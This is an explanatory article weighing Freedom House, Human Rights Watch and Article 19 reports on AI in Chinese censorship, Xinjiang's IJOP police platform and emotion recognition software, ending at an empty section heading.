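# Human rights groups on AI-enabled censorship and surveillance in China

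## What do the rights groups claim, and how does Freedom House support it?

The Chinese government censors its internet more heavily than almost any other state, and its police run surveillance networks that combine cameras, phone data and official records. For about a decade, human rights groups have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) strengthens both. Reports by three of these groups come up often in that discussion. Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit founded in 1941, promotes democracy and scores countries every year on political and internet freedom. Human Rights Watch, based in New York, investigates abuses around the world. In 2019 it reverse-engineered a phone app belonging to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that gathers data on residents of Xinjiang, in China's far west, and flags people for officials to investigate. Article 19, a London group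 named after the free-speech article in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, published a study in 2021 of the Chinese market for emotion recognition, software whose makers say it can infer a person's feelings from their face, voice or body.

### Controls that came before AI

Much of what these groups object to does not need AI. Internet traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through state-controlled gateways, and the filtering there is the basis of the Great Firewall. Freedom House's *China*, the country report in its 2024 internet survey, lists Google's search engine, Wikipedia, Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube, the New York Times and the BBC among the blocked services. GreatFire.org, which tracks the filtering, counted over 100,000 blocked websites in February 2024. Tens of millions of people get round the blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which send their traffic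 through a server elsewhere, though the government has banned unlicensed VPNs since 2017.

Within China, the state relies on companies to delete most banned material. The messaging service WeChat and the microblog Sina Weibo must find and remove it themselves, and companies that do this poorly risk fines, closure or the prosecution of their staff. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), said it closed 14,624 websites and 127,878 social media accounts in 2023. The rules are vague, the detailed lists of forbidden topics become public only when leaked, and users have no formal way to appeal.

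The state has also targeted anonymity. Platforms must register users under their real names and national ID numbers. Buying a SIM card requires registration too, and since December 2019 mobile customers have had to have their faces scanned. These rules make posts traceable to individuals. Freedom House cites an activist's database of more than 2,500 criminal prosecutions for expression between 2013 and 2024, most of them over online comments.

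### Use, scale and effect

Given all this, the statement that AI strengthens repression in China can mean several different things, and each needs its own kind of proof.

The claim about use is that Chinese authorities employ AI for censorship or surveillance. A regulation, a contract or a piece of software can establish this. The claim about scale is that AI makes repression faster, cheaper or wider in reach. Supporting it requires comparing how many posts or people censors and police can process now with how many they could process before, and at what cost. The claim about effect is that AI makes repression better at preventing dissent or controlling what people know. Greater volume does not prove this, because a filter might delete ten times as many posts and leave the public as well informed as before if people switch to puns and screenshots.

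### Freedom on the Net 2023

The best-known statement of all these claims is Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2023: The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Freedom on the Net is an annual report that scores each country's internet freedom from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The 2023 edition covers 70 countries, home to 88 percent of the world's internet users, from June 2022 to May 2023. More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed, using 21 indicators. Obstacles to access account for 25 of the 100 points, limits on content for 35 and violations of user rights for 40. The scores are structured expert judgements, a sensible way to compare countries with very different levels of freedom, but they were not designed to isolate the contribution of one technology.

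Freedom House says AI can make censorship, surveillance and disinformation "easier, faster, cheaper, and more effective". This combines the claim about scale (the first three adjectives) with the claim about effect (the last). Freedom House is also more confident in some places than in others. In the key findings, it says AI "can serve as" an amplifier of repression, but in the first paragraph of the main essay, it says the uptake of AI has already increased the scale, speed and efficiency of repression.

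Four counts accompany the claim. All four are numbers of countries worldwide, and none measures anything in China:

- At least 22 countries have laws that require or encourage platforms to remove speech with machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from examples and does not depend on a programmer to write them.
- In at least 47, governments used commentators to manipulate online discussion, double the number of a decade earlier.
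- In at least 16, somebody used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to distort information on political or social issues. Freedom House considers this an undercount, since AI-made material is hard to identify.
- In 41, a record, governments blocked websites with political, social or religious content.

Only the figures of 22 and 16 concern AI. The figure of 47 mostly concerns paid people, and website blocking is older than any of the systems discussed here.

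The figure of 22 countries also measures legal pressure, and a country can be counted without anyone having observed the software in use. A country qualifies if its law requires automated moderation or sets removal deadlines so tight that platforms could hardly meet them by hand. Nigeria, which Freedom House discusses in this context, gives companies 48 hours to remove content after an official notice, but Freedom House adds that it is unclear how far the government has enforced the rule under its current president. Freedom House's press release *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023) states that the 22 countries "mandate" machine learning and omits the words "or incentivize."

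Freedom House's documents also differ in how they use the word "supercharge". The key findings use it for disinformation, which generative AI "threatens to supercharge", but say more mildly that AI has let governments "enhance and refine" censorship. In the press release, Michael Abramowitz, then president of Freedom House, said that AI "can be used to supercharge censorship, surveillance" and disinformation. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023), a staff post explaining the report the next day, again used the word only for disinformation. The claim that Freedom House found AI to be supercharging Chinese surveillance therefore rests on its president's remark about what AI could do.

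The 2023 booklet covers surveillance less than its other topics. Surveillance appears in the central claim and the opening paragraph, but the chapters deal with disinformation, censorship and regulation, and the staff post says the report explores two ways AI undermines internet freedom, neither of which is surveillance. Freedom House covers surveillance in China in its country reports. The 2024 report says that a third of Chinese counties bought surveillance equipment, including cameras with facial recognition, in 2019 alone. That figure comes from a study by the magazine ChinaFile of procurement records, the government tenders and contracts that show what an agency sought or bought but not how well it works. On Xinjiang, Freedom House relies in part on Human Rights Watch, so the two groups' reports are not independent confirmations.

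### From legal duty to quiet removal

The argument most relevant to China is in Freedom House's censorship chapter. A government bans certain speech and holds platforms responsible for it. The platforms then turn to automated detection, which works faster and at a larger scale than human censors could. Because the software is more precise than blocking a whole site, fewer users notice that anything is missing, and because a company removes the content, the state's role is hard to see. As a result, the censorship angers fewer people. Freedom House connects this with the "digital dictator's dilemma", in which censorship gives a ruler more control but causes public resentment. AI may reduce that resentment.

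The evidence for the legal duty is good, but it gets weaker further along the chain. India's rules require large platforms to use AI-based tools against broadly defined categories of content. When the government ordered YouTube and Twitter in early 2023 to restrict a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, those rules also required them to scan for other posts sharing the film. Vietnam gives platforms one day to remove "toxic" content and has explicitly told companies to use AI to do it.

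Freedom House offers no survey, experiment or comparison between places with more and less automation to support the later steps of the argument, that users notice the censorship less and so resent it less. This is a reasonable inference, and Freedom House's certainty varies accordingly. It writes in one passage that AI "may ease" the dictator's dilemma and in another that AI censorship is already "minimizing public backlash".

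Protests in China during the same months fit poorly with the idea that automation had made Chinese censorship hard to see. In November 2022, a deadly fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, set off protests against COVID-19 lockdowns. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to mock how extreme the censorship was, people online coined hashtags such as "white paper exercise" to evade the censors, and the central government reversed its lockdown policy nationwide. Freedom House rightly presents this as a story of resilience, but it also shows that a great many people had noticed the censorship and objected to it. We cannot tell from one episode what AI added to the system.

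According to Freedom House's 2024 country report, the government responded by ordering social media companies to hire more censors. The order shows that officials still wanted people to censor content, whatever the software could do.

The same country report has firmer evidence for the claim about use. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, found that WeChat filters images, which catches users who put their words into pictures to get around text filters. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the party newspaper People's Daily sell moderation systems that target political content. The claim about use therefore holds with a small adjustment, since the authorities often pressure companies to run the AI instead of running it themselves.

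Freedom House researchers reported in August 2023 that almost 20 percent of a sample of 4,170 Weibo posts with dissent-related language had disappeared, while about four in five remained online. The figure does not show whether software or staff deleted the posts, and without an earlier sample it cannot show whether the deletion rate has changed.

### The Chinese examples

Most of the Chinese material in the 2023 report concerns chatbots. In February 2023 regulators ordered Tencent and Ant Group to block access to ChatGPT through their services. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. The government also required developers' training data to meet standards of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", as the Communist Party defines these, and their systems' output to reflect "core socialist values". In June 2023 the CAC approved 41 suppliers of generative AI services,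 and five chatbots reached the public in August. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, where the army killed protesters in 1989, and Chinese chatbots repeated the party's claims about Taiwan.

A technical committee later set a numerical limit for the training rules. The 2024 country report records that, from February 2024, developers may not train on a dataset if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal and harmful information".

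These examples are solid, but they mostly show the state censoring AI rather than using AI to censor. Regulators kept ChatGPT out of WeChat much as they had blocked Google and Wikipedia. The rules on output come closer to using AI to censor, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests directly censors the topic for someone who might otherwise have looked it up. Freedom House suggests that chatbots with state-controlled sources could become "force multipliers for censorship". In 2023 that was a forecast based on a handful of refusals, but researchers have since tested Chinese chatbots much more systematically.

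Freedom House acknowledged limits to its argument. It called generative AI a "double-edged sword" for authoritarian governments, since a chatbot trained on the global internet might give people in closed countries indirect access to information their rulers suppress. It noted that older methods persist and that automated filters may struggle when a crisis brings a flood of unexpected posts. Mass protests in 2022 and 2023 overwhelmed Iran's censorship system, one of the more advanced, so the authorities cut internet connections. Automated moderation also removes material nobody meant to ban, especially posts in slang or languages other than English.

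### A score with no room to fall

China's Freedom on the Net score cannot measure the damage done by AI, though people often quote it next to statements about AI. China scored 9 out of 100 in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2023 that was the worst score of the 70 countries. In 2024 Myanmar also scored 9, and The Star's *Myanmar and China have lowest internet freedom* (2024) noted that it was the first country in a decade to match China for last place. For 2026, Radio Farda's Persian-language *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reported that Iran had dropped from 13 to 9, level with China and Myanmar, which means China scored 9 again.

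The breakdown in Freedom House's *China*, the country page for 2025, explains why the number does not move.

| What the indicator covers | China in 2025 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and connection speed | 5 | 6 |
| Cost and reach of access | 1 | 3 |
| State control over connectivity | 1 | 6 |
| Diversity and reliability of information | 1 | 4 |
| Ability to mobilise online | 1 | 6 |
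| Blocking and filtering | 0 | 6 |
| Forced deletion of content | 0 | 4 |
| State surveillance | 0 | 6 |
| Data collection by companies | 0 | 6 |
| The other twelve indicators together | 0 | 53 |

China already scores zero on every Freedom House indicator that AI would be likely to affect, from blocking to surveillance. Its total score for violations of user rights is 0 out of 40, as it was in 2024. The state-surveillance score could not fall further even if every police station in China installed a flawless facial recognition system. More than half of China's remaining points come from the quality of its networks, which helps both users and censors.

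AI does not appear in any of the 21 questions, either. Freedom House also tracks nine "key internet controls", such as blocked websites and arrested users, and AI is not among them. The 2023 edition recorded all nine in China. So the score is good evidence that internet freedom in China is extremely poor, but it has no bearing on the claims about scale and effect.

### Beijing's objections, and the money

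Chinese officials and state media reject this kind of report and often criticise Freedom House's funding. In reply to the 2014 edition, the state newspaper Global Times wrote that most of the group's funding came from the US government and that it had close ties to the Department of Defense, attributing both points to Western media (translated in Chinascope's *Huanqiu Assails How Freedom House Ranks China on Internet Freedom*). In March 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a long attack on the American record on free speech. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024), the ministry accused the United States of smearing China under the guise of free speech and of manipulating the issue abroad to preserve its dominance. Newsweek quoted the Chinese spokesperson Liu Pengyu as saying of blocked platforms that foreign services were welcome if they observed Chinese law, a position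 that treats the Great Firewall as ordinary law enforcement.

The objection about funding is partly right. Donors to the 2023 report included Amazon, Google, Verizon, the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, several foundations and the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. Freedom House stated that donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or recommendations. Outsiders cannot verify that, but they can follow the footnotes, and many of those in the China report lead to the CAC's own announcements and published Chinese regulations. The objection also does not apply to all three groups, since Human Rights Watch has a policy of refusing government money.

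Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) records that the State Department terminated its grant to the organization on March 4, 2025. China's score stayed at 9 afterward, but this proves little about whether the funding had influenced it, because a score at the floor would have stayed there under any donor. Freedom House also took three points off the United States in its 2025 edition, which is a bit more informative.

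The loss of the money did change the research. By Freedom House's count, the 2024 edition drew on more than 95 independent researchers in 72 countries. In 2025 Freedom House shortened the China report, citing budget constraints. In 2026 it paused coverage of 34 countries and kept 38. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, found that Freedom House could no longer work with researchers and local organisations across all the countries it assesses. Staff now write the summaries and consult independent experts on only some of them. This weakens a method that relies on expert judgement, especially on questions that are hard to answer from Washington, such as what Chinese censors are doing with new software.

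### China and AI in the later editions

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) reports significant developments in Chinese censorship, though few of them depend on AI. Researchers found provincial authorities blocking websites on their own, sometimes at ten times the scale of the national firewall, and the country page lists Henan as one such province. Leaked documents confirmed that a Chinese company had exported Great Firewall technology to other governments, including Myanmar's. The country page also covers a national digital identity system, in force since July 2025, under which users give official documents to the state and receive a credential for internet services. The government says the system is meant to keep personal data from companies, while rights activists see it as a further loss of anonymity. On AI, Freedom House now stresses that governments are investing in domestic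 AI industries and that their choices will shape what chatbots tell people where safeguards are weak.

Coverage of the subject had shrunk further by 2026. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of that edition, concentrates on shutdowns in Iran and Russia and on age checks for social media. It describes China's government as having "adopted the language of child protection" to erode anonymity. Draft rules from June 2025 list the "harmful" information that services should keep from minors, much of which simply contradicts the party's account of itself. Only one sentence in the essay addresses AI and Chinese censorship, noting continuing concern that AI models can reinforce the censorship of regimes like those in Russia and China.

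## How does Xinjiang's police platform decide whom to investigate?

Human Rights Watch has spent years studying the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang. The authorities introduced it during their "Strike Hard" campaign, which they describe as a fight against terrorism. The campaign has affected the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and during it the authorities held an estimated one million people in "political education" camps without charge or trial.

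### How Human Rights Watch studied it

Human Rights Watch first wrote about the platform in February 2018, in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*. It used procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016, official and state media reports, and interviews. The notices named the supplier, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), and the kinds of equipment that feed the platform. Two people said they had seen the computer interface produce lists of people for the police to round up. Little was known about how the software produced those lists.

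Early that year the group also obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The app was publicly available at the time, according to Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang, China* (2019). The group worked with Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, taking it apart to learn what it does. It published the results in May 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, which describes a version of the app from November 2017.

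The researchers had no username or password, so they never logged in, and they did not connect to the police servers. They rebuilt some of the app's screens and worked out others from the code. Human Rights Watch wrote that the central system, which selects whom to flag, "remains largely a black box".

Cure53's technical report, *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018), documents 24 findings from ten days of work and grades each by certainty. Cure53 said it had proved four human rights violations, although its index grades only three findings "proven" and one "evident". The proven findings include the checking of people's electricity use. Another fifteen are "assumed", because the wider context was missing, and five are "unclear". Human Rights Watch had suspected, for example, that officers could scan books and look up the titles, but Cure53 found nothing in the app that used the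 code for this. The firm also could not see what happened to reports after officials submitted them.

The US government-funded Open Technology Fund paid for Cure53's work. Beijing's objection to American funding is therefore partly valid here, even though Human Rights Watch itself refuses government money. But sceptics can examine the evidence, because Human Rights Watch published the screenshots in Chinese and English.

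### From a data point to a police visit

The platform combines data from devices, existing records and information collected by officials. Cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, watch places such as schools, supermarkets and the homes of religious figures. "Wifi sniffers" collect the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints report ID card and licence plate numbers, and some have "data doors" that secretly read identifying numbers from the phones of people walking through. The platform also draws on records of vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and electricity use. Officials collect the rest on home visits, where they ask about religion, relatives and travel abroad, and enter details as minor as height and blood type.

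The platform flags people who buy petrol for a car registered to someone else. Under rules that took effect in July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang must swipe their ID cards before they can buy petrol, while equipment at the station entrance reads the number plate. If a woman fills up her brother's car, the platform detects that she is not the registered owner and alerts a nearby official, with details of when and how often the car has visited petrol stations. The official has to find out the reason for the mismatch and choose it from a menu: borrowed, bought or sold, rented, hired, or other. The official then sends back a form recording whether the case looks suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. Human Rights Watch could not display this form and reconstructed it from the source code.

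Other alerts work in much the same way:

| What sets off the alert | What the official has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | Whether the person has bought appliances, is renovating, farms, or has no explanation |
| The platform loses track of a phone, ID card or vehicle | Why it went "off-grid" |
| Someone stays abroad "too long" | Where the person went, why, and whom they know there |
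| Someone uses a phone or ID card registered to another person | Whether the owner lent it or lost it, for example |
| Someone's relative has opened a new phone account | Why the relative wanted the number |

Officials also record whether a person uses any of 51 "suspicious" network tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype, iMessage and many VPNs. Another menu lists 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who have given up smartphones, and people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door. A few types concern violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up, but most describe ordinary life.

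Officers at checkpoints may have less discretion. When the platform recognises a person passing through, its code provides for three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. Elsewhere, the platform sends out lists of names, and officials are supposed to act on them the same day. These officials weigh the platform's data with other information, such as how a person behaves at political study meetings.

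Police and other administrative officials then decide alone whether to detain someone. Human Rights Watch found in *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) that neither prosecutors nor courts appeared to be involved, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

Supervisors use the same app to monitor officials. It logs an official's location with each submission and scores the official's performance, and supervisors can use it to assign more tasks. Falling behind can be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detain officials they consider disloyal.

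### What happened to the people it flagged

Leaked government documents give some idea of how often an alert ended in detention, which the app's code cannot show. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published some of these documents in November 2019 as the China Cables. ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation* reports that in one week of June 2017, officials in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to "education and training", the government's name for the camps.

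That figure comes from an internal circular, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). During that week the platform gave local authorities in four prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent about 64 percent of them to the camps, arrested another 706 on criminal charges or suspicion, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and recorded 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being.

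In Hotan, officials sent 75 percent of the flagged people to camps, compared with 68 percent in Kashgar, 55 percent in Aksu and 28 percent in Kizilsu. Some totals in the English translation do not add up, but the discrepancies are too small to explain these differences. The prefectures may have received different kinds of suspects. Still, such a wide range suggests that a flag did not automatically send someone to a camp, and that a lot depended on the local officials who handled it.

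Another circular, the *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), came out four days later and concerns Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. The platform had screened about 1.87 million Uyghur users of Zapya and picked out 40,557 with "harmful tags". The bulletin ordered local authorities to investigate them one by one and to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion into "concentrated training", so a person could be sent there without having done anything in particular.

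Human Rights Watch's 2020 findings come from a different leak, a spreadsheet headed "List of IJOP Trainees", which the group received from Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster. The sheet names over 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and gives reasons for their detention. The platform had flagged one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When the researchers rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. Uyghurs abroad also recognised 18 names on the list as immediate family members, which is good evidence that it is genuine. The list can't show how many flagged people stayed free, because it contains only people whom officials detained, so the weekly figures from 2017 are more useful for that question.

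Another leaked file covers how officials decided whether to release people. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) analyses this 137-page document, which comes from a county in Hotan and sets out why officials had interned 311 people. Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, considers the document the strongest evidence up to that time that Beijing was punishing ordinary religious practice. It mentions the IJOP repeatedly, so officials seem to have consulted the platform about releases as well as arrests.

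Former residents quoted in Human Rights Watch's 2019 report also described police searching phones without explanation. One man said officers stopped his car, plugged in his iPhone and handed it back after five minutes. He said people did not know which apps or files counted as unlawful. A woman said the authorities found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them it came installed on new phones in the country where he lived, and she sent a receipt for the phone, but shortly afterwards they took him to a camp. Her account does not show whether the platform had flagged him first.

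Officials also sent people to camps without using the platform. An official who worked with it told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that after a while "there were quotas for arrests in all the locales". The official said that they and their colleagues began arresting people at random to fill the quotas, including drunks, people who argued with neighbours and people they thought lazy, and accused them of extremism. The share of detentions that resulted from the platform is therefore unknown.

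### How much of this is AI?

Most of the functions the app reveals do not need artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch wrote that much of the system appears to work through "simple conditional statements" of the form "if a, then b". To flag the borrowed car, a computer only has to compare two ID numbers, following a rule that a person wrote. Machine-learning software would instead learn from past cases which behaviour to treat as suspicious.

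Two similar searches in the leaked circulars could have been run on any ordinary database. The *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that the platform found 4,122 people who had used the same ID card to open and close an account at least three times. The *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports on 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become citizens of other countries and applied for Chinese visas.

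Some parts of the platform may be more sophisticated. Bulletin No. 14 refers to tags with "harmful weights" and tells officials to take harsher measures when several tags make a person seem more dangerous. This sounds like a points system, though somebody could have set the points by hand. In 2016, a police researcher in Kashgar prefecture said of a local data platform that if a person who usually buys 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly buys 15, officers go and check. Either a fixed threshold or a statistical model of each person's habits could flag that purchase. Human Rights Watch says it is unclear how much the central IJOP system uses big-data algorithms, if at all.

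Machine learning is easier to find in the equipment that feeds the platform, such as facial recognition cameras, which depend on it. One of the app's screens, labelled "embassy alert", also shows how closely a person's photo matches the one on their ID.

Human Rights Watch's original 2019 report wrongly said that the app used Face++, a facial recognition product of the Chinese company Megvii, to compare faces with ID photos. Megvii denied any connection and later said that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the code. Human Rights Watch checked and agreed. Its *Corrections* states that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and did not work, and that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in that version of the app. Human Rights Watch then removed Megvii's name from its recommendations. News outlets had repeated the claim, and on June 6, 2019, ABC News added a note about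 the correction to Ordonez and Jung's *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens*. The mistake was serious for Megvii but has little bearing on the rest of the report, because the evidence for facial recognition at checkpoints comes from other parts of the code and from procurement notices.

The platform's builders and critics have both described it in grander terms than this. CETC announced in 2016 that it would predict terrorism from data on citizens' everyday behaviour. The Tunisian outlet Inkyfada, an ICIJ partner, put "arrest by algorithm" in the headline of *China Cables* (2019). In its 2020 statement, Human Rights Watch said that technology was "turbocharging" repression in Xinjiang, but also called predictive policing a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for it. These two descriptions can both be true, because the platform could produce thousands of names a week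 while being very bad at identifying who was dangerous.

The platform also needed a lot of human work. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red. The official who described the quotas said that nobody could finish all the checks properly, so colleagues asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and filled in the form with the answer they wanted. Their superiors had noticed similar problems by June 2017, and complained in Bulletin No. 14 of "mediocre handling" and of alerts about dead people whose documents someone else was still using.

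The authorities use AI in their cameras, but nobody has yet shown that they use it to choose suspects. The platform clearly let the police screen a population too large for any group of officers to check by hand, but it did this mainly by linking databases and using an enormous number of staff.

### The counterterrorism defence

The Chinese government says it is protecting Xinjiang from terrorism. ICIJ reported that the government called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres "established for the prevention of terrorism". Xinjiang has had real attacks, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. In a March 2019 policy paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. The Xinjiang police have also credited the IJOP with solving crimes, though the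 two cases they publicised involved a petty thief and an unlawful financial transaction.

The charge of fabrication is hard to reconcile with the Aksu spreadsheet, a separate leak in which relatives recognised the names. Human Rights Watch's main reply to the rest of the defence is that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that the number of arrests is a poor measure of violence. For example, an "abnormal" beard can count as extremism. The authorities attributed only about 10 percent of the detentions on the Aksu list to terrorism or extremism, and did not accuse any of those people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because they were related to somebody else under suspicion.

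This is a strong answer to the government's claim that it targets terrorists "with precision", but it does not rule out that such heavy surveillance stopped some attacks. People outside the government have no good way to check, because officials tightly control information about violence in the region.

The UN human rights office's own assessment, published on August 31, 2022, concluded that abuses in Xinjiang "may constitute" crimes against humanity. Beijing dismissed the assessment. The UN rights chief, Volker Türk, said in August 2024 that many problematic laws and policies were still in place, and in February 2026 he regretted China's lack of follow-up. His office has given no substantive public update on its monitoring of Xinjiang since 2022.

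### Is the platform still in use?

By 2018 and 2019 officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built a system of the same name, for nearly $43 million, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which is the region with the highest concentration of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the authorities there use it.

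The group's most recent statement, *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (August 2026), says that some of the camps appear to have closed, but that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison and current evidence shows that mass surveillance continues. The statement does not mention the IJOP. The records of the platform's use in Xinjiang that Human Rights Watch described in 2020 date from 2019 at the latest, so they do not show whether officials still use it, have replaced it or have merged it into another system.

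## What did Article 19 find about emotion recognition in China?

The police platform in Xinjiang flags people for actions such as filling up a relative's car, while emotion recognition software supposedly detects how people feel. Vidushi Marda, then a programme officer at Article 19, and Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, investigated the Chinese market for this software in Article 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021).

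Article 19 relied on published material, mostly in Chinese. It searched two academic databases and a business directory that tagged 19 companies as working on emotion recognition. Eight of these fitted the fields it wanted to study (public security, driving safety and education), and articles about the eight led to another 19, for a total of 27. It favoured companies with credible coverage and named customers, which made the claims easier to check but left the sample unrepresentative. A few of the 27 may have closed by 2021.

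Ten of the companies offered products for public security and eleven for education. Taigusys, based in Shenzhen, offered both. Car manufacturers tended to combine emotion recognition with fatigue detection. When a reporter tried one Great Wall Motors model, the software classified the reporter as angry and the car played more up-tempo music.

Emotion recognition is a loose category and includes systems that classify behaviour rather than emotion. Hanwang Education's classroom cameras, for instance, sort pupils by whether they are listening, writing, answering questions, interacting with classmates or sleeping.

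### From a face to an alert

A typical system finds a face in the camera image and marks points on it. Software from Xinktech, a company in Nanjing, marks 68 points. A machine-learning model then compares the pattern with examples that people have labelled "anger" or "fear", and picks the closest label. Xinktech's software has eight labels, including calmness and contempt. Some products also estimate heart rate or blood flow from tiny changes in the light on a person's skin. If the result crosses a threshold, the software alerts a guard, police officer or teacher.

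The labelled examples are a weak point. Police officers helped Xinktech label more than 2,000 hours of video. Interrogation software from Miaodong, a startup in Guizhou province, was reportedly right only half the time until the local police shared recordings of interrogations. The company then put the software's accuracy at 80 percent. Such figures usually measure how often the software agrees with the people who labelled the footage, who could not directly observe what a suspect was thinking or feeling.

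The Shenzhen company CM Cross sells an interrogation platform that estimates a suspect's heart rate and blood pressure from video. It suggests types of questions to the officer and displays a "Tension Index" with readings such as "normal", "moderate attention" and "additional inspection suggested". The officer can't tell from a high reading whether the suspect is lying or just afraid of the police.

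The best-documented classroom system is one that Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School developed with Hikvision, the world's biggest maker of surveillance cameras, and presented in May 2018. Cameras scanned students' faces every 30 seconds, and software sorted their expressions into seven emotions and their behaviour into six types, such as reading or raising a hand. Each student received an A, B or C. Twenty minutes into a lesson, the teacher's screen listed the inattentive students for three minutes, while monitors in the hallways showed how many students were making "sour faces".

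But the school's managers said that the only behaviour the system counted against students was resting their heads on their desks, and that students who did it often enough got a C. If so, the alerts depended on posture and very little on the seven emotions.

### The scientific objection

Much emotion recognition software assumes that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, shared by people everywhere. The psychologist Paul Ekman promoted this idea from the 1960s. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews it against research on adults in many cultures, children, and people born blind. Article 19 bases its scientific criticism largely on this review.

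Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. A reliable sign of anger would appear most of the time when people are angry, and a specific one would rarely appear when they are not. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

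A high rate of false alarms matters most when the police are looking for something rare. If one traveller in 10,000 is planning an attack, software that catches every attacker but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 500 innocent people for each attacker.

Ahmed and Marda go further than the review by calling the technology pseudoscientific, since Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry some information about feelings. Researchers still disagree about how much. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which covered reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan, researchers used viewers' facial responses to predict the average feeling each video produced "with remarkable accuracy". However, individuals varied a lot, and interrogators and teachers judge individuals. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) raises the possibility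 that sensitive cameras could detect patterns that the human eye misses. But even deliberate expressions vary. In the photographs in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), actors posing for detailed scenarios portrayed only three of 13 types of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency.

### The rights objection, and why Article 19 wanted a ban

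Ahmed and Marda also object to emotion recognition on grounds that would apply even if it worked. Under international human rights law, a state may intrude on privacy only if a law provides for it, the aim is legitimate, and the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. They argue that constantly analysing people's faces fails this test. They add that freedom of expression includes the right to express nothing, and that suspects have a right to silence.

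Better software would make the problem of silence worse, because refusing to talk gives a suspect some protection from a bad lie detector but would give none from a perfect one. Some companies hint at this as a selling point. EmoKit, which makes interrogation software, noted that changes to Chinese criminal law had raised the standards for evidence, and said that police under pressure to solve cases "urgently need new technologies". Marda told Politico that emotion recognition had no ethical uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity*.

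More data, better sensors and independent tests would be the remedy if inaccuracy were the only problem. Several Chinese education experts proposed roughly this for the Hangzhou system. He Shanyun of Zhejiang University accepted that software might misread a silent, expressionless student, but concluded that researchers needed to run more trials. That would mean filming more students, which is what someone concerned about privacy wants to avoid.

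Article 19 asked China and other governments to ban the development, sale, transfer and use of emotion recognition. It wanted them to act before the technology spread and before Chinese companies could write its assumptions into international technical standards. Its recommendations list no exceptions. The case for a ban looks weaker for a car that plays music to an angry driver than for an interrogation room, although Ahmed and Marda worry that insurers will get the data from cars.

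### What companies advertised, sold and put to use

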